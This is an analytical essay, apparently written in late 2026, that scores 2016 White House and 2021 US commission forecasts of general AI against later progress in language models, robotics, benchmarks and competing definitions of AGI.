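| Hybrid methods at the forefront | Important in some fields, but not the main source of progress | Looks mostly wrong |
| Structured stores of common-sense knowledge | Models picked up most of their common sense from text | Looks wrong |
| More explainable AI as systems become more general | The most general models are among the hardest to interpret | Looks wrong |

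Hybrid methods combine different kinds of AI so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The main example in the draft is neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The commissioners cited a 2020 paper by Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long argued that neural networks alone would not be enough. Another of their examples was a neural network that predicted lake temperatures and had the laws of physics built into it.

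Most of the progress since then came from a simpler approach, in which developers made neural networks larger, trained them on more text, and then improved them through practice and feedback. Hybrids did become important in mathematics, where language models write proofs that a separate program checks by strict logical rules. A generous judge could also count every model that writes and runs code as a hybrid, since code is symbolic. The commissioners did well by that standard, but it is so broad that few if any leading systems would fail it.

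There is a little evidence that neuro-symbolic AI in the stricter sense has yet to become prominent. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, urged the National Science Foundation to set up a research institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI, at a cost of $80–100 million over five years. Advocates usually ask for such institutes when they think a field gets too little attention. But the request also shows that some specialists still expect the approach to matter, particularly where safety is critical, and the decade covered by the commissioners' forecast runs until 2031.

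Their view of common sense has held up less well. The draft says that even the best systems lacked it, and lists three things that would help: better categorisation, "generalized structured ontologies" and advances in language understanding. An ontology here is an organised store of facts about the world, such as that a dropped glass may break. The first source in the footnote is Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering such facts by hand since the 1980s. Most of the progress came instead from language understanding. A model that learns to predict enough text also learns what usually happens to dropped glasses, without anyone writing it down as a rule. The commissioners listed the right answer, but gave no sign of expecting it to make the other two much less necessary.

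They also hoped that this research would lead to AI that was easier to explain and check for bias. Instead, as AI became more general, its networks became larger and more opaque. A language model can give reasons for an answer in plain English, but those reasons don't necessarily describe how it produced the answer.

### Did AI in 2021 lack generality?

In a footnote to both versions, the commissioners listed the limits of statistical machine learning, including that systems "are trained to solve narrow tasks and lack generalization to other related problems" and that they need large amounts of labelled data.

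For most systems in use in 2021, this was fair. The 2021 panel of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, similarly said that most successful recent systems had relied at least partly on examples labelled by people. But GPT-3 was already an exception to both limits, and the commissioners cited it two footnotes later, though only for the quality of its prose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper they cited by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, mainly showed that a single model, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer factual questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. It performed many of these tasks poorly, but it did them without separate training for each, which is the ability the commissioners had said was missing in the earlier footnote.

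The claim that AI systems solve only narrow tasks is plainly out of date in December 2026. The New Lines Institute even calls the old division between "narrow" and "general" models "quaint". That overstates the case, because a model can be useful for thousands of tasks and still fall short of a person on others, and general AI in the White House sense requires the full range. The example in the commissioners' footnote, of a system that meets data in the field very different from its training data, has held up better than the rest of the note. Unfamiliar conditions still cause AI systems to fail in ways that a competent person would not.

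The mistake about generality weakens the rough reason the commissioners gave for their long timeline. They wrote that creating more general AI would require "significant progress across the research areas mentioned in this section", whichever side of the debate about breakthroughs was right. Two decades was a sensible minimum if hybrid reasoning, common sense and learning from few examples were separate problems, each needing its own solution. But one method delivered much of the last two together, and the GPT-3 paper already showed it doing so in a crude form. Someone who still expects a long wait in 2026 needs a different argument, such as that larger models and more training won't fix the remaining weaknesses.

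## The signs of progress the White House report said to watch for

At the 2016 workshops, officials asked AI researchers how the government would know that general AI was getting closer. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three views of how the field would advance, each with its own milestone. Some researchers expected narrow systems to gradually take on broader and less structured work. Their milestone was a robot "as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning tasks". Others expected AI's separate methods to merge, and would look for a single method doing work that had previously needed several. The rest thought progress depended on solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to do or learn another.

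The council put no dates on these milestones, so they cannot be scored as forecasts. But it presented them as signs that general AI might be approaching, and it thought general AI was decades away. So a reader in 2016 would reasonably have expected most of the milestones to take a long time.

### Transfer learning

The council gave the example of a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could use that knowledge to learn much more quickly how to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

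A modest version appeared a month later in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016). Johnson and colleagues trained one network on several language pairs at once, changing the data only by adding a marker at the start of each sentence to name the target language. A network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could then produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish without having been trained on that pair. They called this transfer learning. It was a small step, because the network already knew both languages and could only translate.

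GPT-3 went much further. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did not train it specifically for translation, and 93% of the words in its training text were English. Given 64 sample translations in its instructions, it scored 39.5 for Romanian into English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The best existing system scored 39.9 after training on 608,000 labelled examples, about 9,500 times as many. This comparison understates the data GPT-3 had, because its training text included some Romanian and probably some ready-made translations. GPT-3 was also much worse than the best system at translating English into Romanian, scoring 21.0 against 38.5.

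GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did everything in the council's example. It could competently translate Chinese into French or write a poem in Russian without further training. OpenAI also translated a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, including Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than the previous model had in English. GPT-4 can have learned very little about law or chemistry from Welsh text, so it must have applied what it learned from text in other languages.

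### One method in place of several

In 2016, AI was a collection of separate methods. The council cited the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who divided researchers into five "tribes" that relied on different techniques, such as symbolic logic, probability or artificial evolution. Even researchers working only on language built a different system for each task.

Brown and colleagues describe how this changed. At first, researchers fed general-purpose representations of words into networks designed for one task. By 2018 they could adapt a single pretrained network to almost any language task, so they no longer needed special designs. Each adaptation still took thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples. GPT-3 did not need this adaptation, so one network could switch between tasks without changing its parameters.

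The method then spread beyond language. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that held conversations, captioned images, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, though it was often worse than specialised systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handled text, images and sound in one network. In robotics, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly pretrained network. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such network with single-task specialists in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained network did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

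Researchers therefore met this milestone for language in 2020 and for a much wider range of work by about 2024. One of Domingos's tribes, the "connectionists" who build neural networks, took over most of the field. The merger is incomplete because purpose-built systems still do most commercial warehouse picking and delivery, and language models often pass exact calculations to ordinary software. But the council asked only for a method that covered "a larger domain of applications" than before.

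### Why predicting text made a network general

GPT-3's training repeated one exercise an enormous number of times. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the word that actually follows. The penalty is 9.2 if that probability was 1 in 10,000 and 0.7 if it was 1 in 2. The program then slightly adjusts the network's 175 billion parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text.

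Much text is hard to predict without skills such as translation and addition, which nobody tells the network to learn. After "348 plus 271 is", the penalty for prediction errors stays high until the network can do the sum. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an example from ordinary writing, in which a French phrase about patents is followed by "translated to English" and then the translation. Predicting the next word in that passage gives the network a translation exercise with the answer supplied. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) explains that learning to predict text means solving many smaller reasoning tasks that nobody has labelled.

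A network can lower its penalties by memorising passages, and to some extent it does, but this works poorly when the text is varied. Before 2019, developers mostly trained language models on one kind of text, such as novels or news articles. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 8 million documents of many kinds. Most sentences in such a collection appear only once, so memorising one helps in only one place, while learning to add, or to work out whom "she" refers to, helps in thousands. These skills also share the same parameters, so the network can reuse what it learned from one sort of text on another.

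Getting the network to use these skills turned out to be easy. A user can describe a task, add a few examples and let the network continue the text. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, and it changes none of the parameters. The network is trained on this too, because documents often contain the same small task several times in a row. For instance, spotting the pattern in a list of French words with their English meanings makes the next entry easier to predict.

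How well all this worked depended on the size of the model. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 4% of a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, answered 30% correctly when it was given examples to follow. It still scored far below people on some tests, including a difficult one about what pronouns refer to, where it got 78% and people got 94%. Developers later made models much more reliable by training them on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, but most of the range of what the models could do came from predicting text.

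Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks from its training data. The distinction matters for general AI because people can learn jobs that nobody has written about.

### Footnote 12

In footnote 12, the council had said it was "infeasible to 'generalize' a single Narrow AI solution" into general-purpose intelligent behaviour because separate methods seemed to be needed.

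That was a fair account of what researchers had tried by 2016, but less than four years later it was no longer a good reason to expect a wait of decades. Predicting the next word was a narrow task in 2016, best known from phone keyboards, and it was the one that generalised to other tasks.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 as a new system on much broader data rather than extending a finished application, and nobody has extended a Go program to do legal work. These facts don't support the long timeline, because researchers didn't need to extend a narrow system. They could train a new one on a narrow exercise whose data touched on nearly everything people write about. The council came close to this idea two pages after the footnote, when it described machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". That description fits badly with the claim that every problem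 needs its own method.

### The housecleaning robot

The chat models of about 2023 succeeded at the broad, loosely defined tasks that researchers had in mind, but only those done on a computer. The council's example was a robot that cleans a house, and as of December 2026 no such robot exists.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on particular household jobs, using a five-stage scale that runs from early research to full commercial use. The second stage is "significant limits in lab" and the third is "validated in lab."

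| Job | What robots had managed | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a bedroom | Put clothes in a basket and made beds in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try | Validated in lab |
| Folding basic laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Validated in lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen after a meal | Loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but no robot did the whole job | Significant limits in lab |
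| Taking out the rubbish | Carried bags outside, but never lifted one out of an indoor bin or closed it | Significant limits in lab |

The robots were also two to ten times slower than people, though this matters less if the owner is out.

Figure, a Californian company, ran a more demanding test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 described the rules in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It got no credit for finishing part of a job, and it failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Figure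 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's records of human behaviour had a success rate of only 9%, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

This is fast progress, but the robot is still a long way from cleaning a house. Suppose a routine clean consists of ten chores, and a robot has an independent 56% chance of completing each one. It would finish all ten about 0.3% of the time. To finish all ten nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each chore. 1X, a rival company, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, but Salvador reports that owners will be able to book a remote human expert for chores it can't manage. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, admired the robot's hands but thought it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

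Robots lag behind chat models partly because of data. The internet is full of text, but there is no comparable record of how people move their hands. The robotics company Figure is trying to create one, while Physical Intelligence partly makes up for the gap by adding ordinary web data to its robots' training. Its π0.5 model succeeded 94% of the time with unfamiliar kinds of object, compared with 74% when researchers left the web data out. With familiar objects, the web data made almost no difference. Knowledge from web pages can evidently help a robot arm handle new kinds of object, which is a bigger leap than applying knowledge of Spanish to French.

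The council's definition of general AI covers only cognitive tasks, so a housecleaning robot was a strange choice of milestone. Part of cleaning is cognitive, such as noticing what is out of place or deciding what to do first, and robot makers increasingly use language models for that part. The rest is mostly touch, grip and movement. The lack of a housecleaning robot is therefore strong evidence that machines can't yet do everything people do, but weaker evidence that general AI doesn't exist yet.

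### How far the milestones should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, the working figure for "very unlikely". By 2026, the forecaster has learned that researchers met both the transfer learning and single-method milestones. The more surprising this progress would be if general AI were still a long way off, the more the forecaster should raise the estimate.

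Suppose the chance of meeting both milestones within ten years was 80% if general AI arrives by 2036, and 30% if it does not. By Bayes' rule, meeting them raises a 10% estimate of arrival by 2036 to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 23%. If the 30% were 10% instead, the new estimate would be 47%. The robot's absence in 2026 lowers the estimate. If that absence had a 60% chance when general AI arrives by 2036 and a 90% chance when it does not, the 23% falls to about 16%.

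These inputs are invented, and different ones could give much higher or lower figures. But on almost any reasonable inputs, meeting the two milestones early should raise the estimate, because researchers made much of the progress the council described sooner than its timeline implied.

Meeting the milestones would not prove that researchers had reached general AI. Each milestone came from somebody's guess about what general AI would require, and the guess may have left something out. GPT-3 met the single-method milestone for language but still got 22% of a set of pronoun questions wrong. A sceptic can therefore accept that researchers met a milestone and argue that it was a poor one. This risks changing the standard each time it is met, a risk the council recognised when it remarked that people tend to stop regarding a problem as AI once someone has solved it. In 2016, experts named transfer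 learning more often than any other technical challenge. Anyone who now considers it unimportant should say in advance what would count instead.

### Who was watching

The council wanted the government to notice when researchers reached a milestone. It told its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and to keep the list of milestones up to date (Recommendation 10). It also recommended that the government monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11), and asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, including "the likelihood of milestones being reached soon" (Recommendation 12).

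The administration that received this advice left office three months later. In May 2018 the next administration set up a Select Committee on AI, a group of senior research officials from across the government, mainly to coordinate federal research. In 2019 the committee and its subordinate groups produced an updated research plan and a progress report, which covered what agencies had funded. Neither document updated the list of milestones. Any regular briefings that senior officials received on the subject did not become public.

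Congress came closer to what the council had wanted. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, created an expert committee to advise the President on matters including "progress toward artificial general intelligence". The committee published its first report in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. The report concentrated on trustworthy AI, research funding, the workforce and international cooperation.

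Companies had no general duty to report their progress until President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. This requirement was stronger than Recommendation 12 because it was compulsory, but officials asked about dangers such as help with biological weapons, not about how close general AI was. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

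After that, federal officials again relied mostly on voluntary agreements. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The closest equivalent to Recommendation 10 is the committee of defense officials that Congress created, nine years after the council's report, to forecast AI for their department only.

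Recommendation 11 has been followed most closely, probably because rivalry with China gave each administration its own reason to follow it. The renamed centre's duties include assessing foreign AI systems, and in September 2025 it published a detailed comparison in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones.

### Commercial secrecy

The council also warned that if competition made companies more secretive, progress would be harder to monitor. In 2016 the leading labs published most of their research. As late as 2020, Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for all eight versions of GPT-3. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Other leading American companies became similarly guarded, though several Chinese ones released models that anyone could download and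 study.

The council was right about the cause, but secrecy has had a mixed effect on monitoring. An official can recognise a milestone just by seeing what a system can do, and this has become much easier. In 2016 officials had to ask researchers at a workshop, but by 2023 anyone could open a chat window and ask for a poem in Russian.

Secrecy deprives officials of advance notice, which was the point of asking companies about milestones they expected to reach soon. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March. During those seven months, an official who relied on published work would have thought a much weaker model was the state of the art.

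## How close AI is to general AI in December 2026

No AI system available to the public in December 2026 meets the White House definition of general AI, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks. The best systems can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person, and some unreleased ones have solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. But leading models still make mistakes about simple pictures and do office work less well than an ordinary employee. Some researchers nevertheless say that general AI has arrived, and they mostly accept the same test results as those who disagree.

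### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problem.

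The proofs show that AI can surpass every living person in a demanding field. They are weaker evidence of general AI, partly because a computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail. Few jobs allow this. People still choose the problems and, according to VentureBeat, supply the initial strategies. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

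The White House definition describes a single system, so the strengths of several can't be combined to meet it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just released. Astra helped to formalise and check the proof.

ARC-AGI-3 tests generality more directly, because prior knowledge helps little. The ARC Prize Foundation gives an AI system small turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve every game. When the test launched in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard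 setup.

To score well on ARC-AGI-3, a system must complete levels in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* takes its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, using the median number of moves among those who finished each level. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

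The two setups differ in how much a model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, which raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should succeed on the standard setup. But people who play the games don't have to write down everything they want to remember, so the adapted score is arguably the fairer comparison with them. Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra general AI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life.

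Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The index compares models only with one another, and no score on it marks human-level ability. It can also hide uneven abilities. Lee split an earlier version by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167.

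### Questions that people find easy

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in September that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Two months later, researchers at Google published a test of roughly such questions, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

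The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had already got it wrong. They then tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The same five models passed 86% of families on average.

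A model that answered 97% of questions correctly and made its errors at random would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in a few hard families. Most of these are visual. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

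The comparison with people is less clear than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried the first question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the best models' scores. Even that figure overstates people's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had discarded every family in which fewer than three of the four people got the first question right. They also didn't test whether one person could give sixteen right answers in a family. If human errors were random, a person would pass only about 21% of families, though human errors probably cluster too. The exam is good evidence that the best models have blind spots, but it can't show that people are more reliable overall.

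### Office work and long tasks

Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, marking AI models by the standards it would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that the newest models also fell short of the employee standard. But progress has been quick, since AI failed every task when another Epoch researcher tried to hand over his job in February.

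All-or-nothing marking produces much lower scores. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives models 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and a model must meet 95% of the requirements to pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts. Work that met 90% of the requirements would fail, so this result doesn't contradict Epoch's 65%. Surge AI sells data for training models, which gives it an interest in finding gaps in what they can do.

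The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so this score doesn't mean the model is half as good as a programmer.

How much these failures matter depends on who "a person" is in the White House definition. They count heavily against AI if it has to match a specialist in each field, but hardly at all if it has to match an average adult, because most adults couldn't prepare a complicated tax return or write one of Epoch's research articles.

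Task length alone no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the Navier–Stokes agents worked towards one goal for more than three days. But a computer can check much of the work in both cases. Epoch's tasks are harder to check, and the model has to work out what the job requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, strictly defines AGI as AI that can automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. Current models cannot yet do Epoch's routine work to an employee's standard, so they are well short of METR's definition.

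### Measuring general AI directly

The most detailed attempt to quantify general AI is *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). It defines general AI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills. This definition removes the White House's ambiguity about "a person" and excludes physical skills. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the US commission, is a co-author.

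The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
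| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the newest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' web page was still GPT-5's 57%. Later models would almost certainly score higher. For instance, GPT-5 lost a reasoning point because it failed to infer hidden rules from feedback, which GPT-6 Astra clearly can do in ARC-AGI-3's games.

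The zero for storing memories is harder to dismiss. This ability, part of what researchers call continual learning, includes learning a colleague's preferences, remembering last week's meeting and following a procedure learned days ago. Developers compensate for its absence by giving the model long records of earlier work or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. ARC-AGI-3 shows that good record-keeping can help a model do very well within one game, but not whether the same approach would work over several months in a job.

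Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting every ability equally and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by "amnesia", and they advise readers to look at the whole profile of scores.

GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on which average is used. Its ten scores have an ordinary mean of 5.7 out of 10. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero. The White House phrase "the full range" is closer to the geometric mean, since excellent mathematics can't make up for having no lasting memory. By that standard, a system's weakest score is the most useful figure.

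### The case that general AI already exists

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They propose judging machines as we judge one another, by accumulating evidence. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues thought language models had reached the first two levels, and the autumn's proofs give AI a fair claim to the third.

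This is a good argument against demanding perfection. No person has mastered every subject, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made a related point to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He separates how general a system is from how good it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. On this view, general AI arrived with those models and has been improving since.

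*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical response to the commentary, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. The distinction matters for the White House forecast because the council required AI to be both general and at least as good as a person. The comparison with individuals also works against AI in one respect, because people can keep learning. Someone who knows nothing about tax can study it, practise for a few years and become an accountant. This ability is a large part of what makes people general, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

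Company leaders have made the same claim with less argument. After GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test, and both companies gain if investors believe them. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it is "sort of" here. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* does use a definition, which the consultancy set 13 months in advance, but it is loose enough to cover a system that works well only in one field and under close supervision.

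### Near, or missing something?

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He admits this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. He still finds important areas where the model falls well behind people, but says simple errors are no longer the problem.

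People who think general AI is near rely mainly on how quickly gaps have closed. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to above 70% in eight months, even on the standard setup. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a hard strategy game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long. AI is also speeding up research, including research on AI itself, which Croxton (2026) describes in *‘I was seriously wrong’* as a possible runaway loop.

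Benchmarks may exaggerate this speed. Their designers look for things current models do badly, so scores start low and have room to rise. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Both problems would explain why models can reach top scores on one benchmark after another and still do disappointing work in real jobs. But they don't explain Epoch's own results, which also show models improving quickly on ordinary work.

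Other researchers think something essential is missing. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to absorb the whole internet or use so much computing power. He may be right about intelligence, but the White House definition concerns only behaviour, so an inefficient system could meet it. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, said that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. But the council required only that a system match a person, so Goertzel's first criticism concedes much of the case that Astra qualifies. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, but it makes it harder to argue that AI as a whole lacks creativity.

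Continual learning is a much better candidate for what AI still lacks. A system that cannot build up skill and local knowledge over months won't match a competent colleague, even if it gets better at mathematics. The best counterargument is that notes, search and long records might eventually do the same job as human memory. A convincing test would have to follow one system through months of changing work and compare it with a new employee who started on the same day.

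### How the definition settles the verdict

All these people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether general AI exists, because they define it differently. Agüera y Arcas already counted the language models of 2023 as general AI. On a strict reading of the White House definition, neither those models nor today's qualify. Neither verdict changed between 2023 and 2026, although AI went from making mistakes in school algebra to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

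New results matter most for definitions in between, such as Mollick's, which AI almost meets and could fully meet after one more model release. They matter less when a definition is unclear about what counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds this problem even in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

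The table below uses two definitions. The strict one is the White House's, reading "a person" as a competent adult and counting lasting learning as a cognitive task. The loose one, which is close to Chen and colleagues' view, requires broad competence and expert ability in several fields but allows weak spots. A claim has "failed" if general AI has arrived in a period when its authors ruled that out or thought it improbable. It is "in doubt" if general AI has not arrived but recent progress makes arrival before the due date a serious possibility. It would be "standing" if there were little reason to expect such an early arrival, but no claim meets this condition.

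The strict column is the fairer test of the White House report, because the council defined its term. The covering letter is easier to challenge, because it set a lower standard that some readers would say Claude Fable 5.2 has already met. The US commission's report is also easier to challenge under the loose column, because its wording is vaguer.

| Official claim about general AI | Strict definition | Loose definition |
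|---|---|---|
| White House letter, October 2016: very unlikely within 20 years | In doubt | Failed |
| White House report, page 7: not for at least decades | In doubt | Failed |
| White House report, footnote 14: expert dates from 2030 to centuries away | Not scorable | Not scorable |
| White House economics report, December 2016: unlikely within 20 years | In doubt | Failed |
| Hall and Pesenti, 2017: no date given | Not scorable | Not scorable |
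| US commission, January 2021 draft: breakthroughs decades away | In doubt | Failed |

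## How the White House judgment compares with other forecasts, then and now

In 2016, some other informed people gave figures close to the White House's 10%, which makes it somewhat easier to excuse, but others gave two to four times as much. Part of the spread came from how researchers worded their questions. Forecasts made in 2026 disagree even more, so any interim score for the White House depends heavily on whose estimate is used.

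### The survey the White House cited

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The table gives each group's median answers.

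| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

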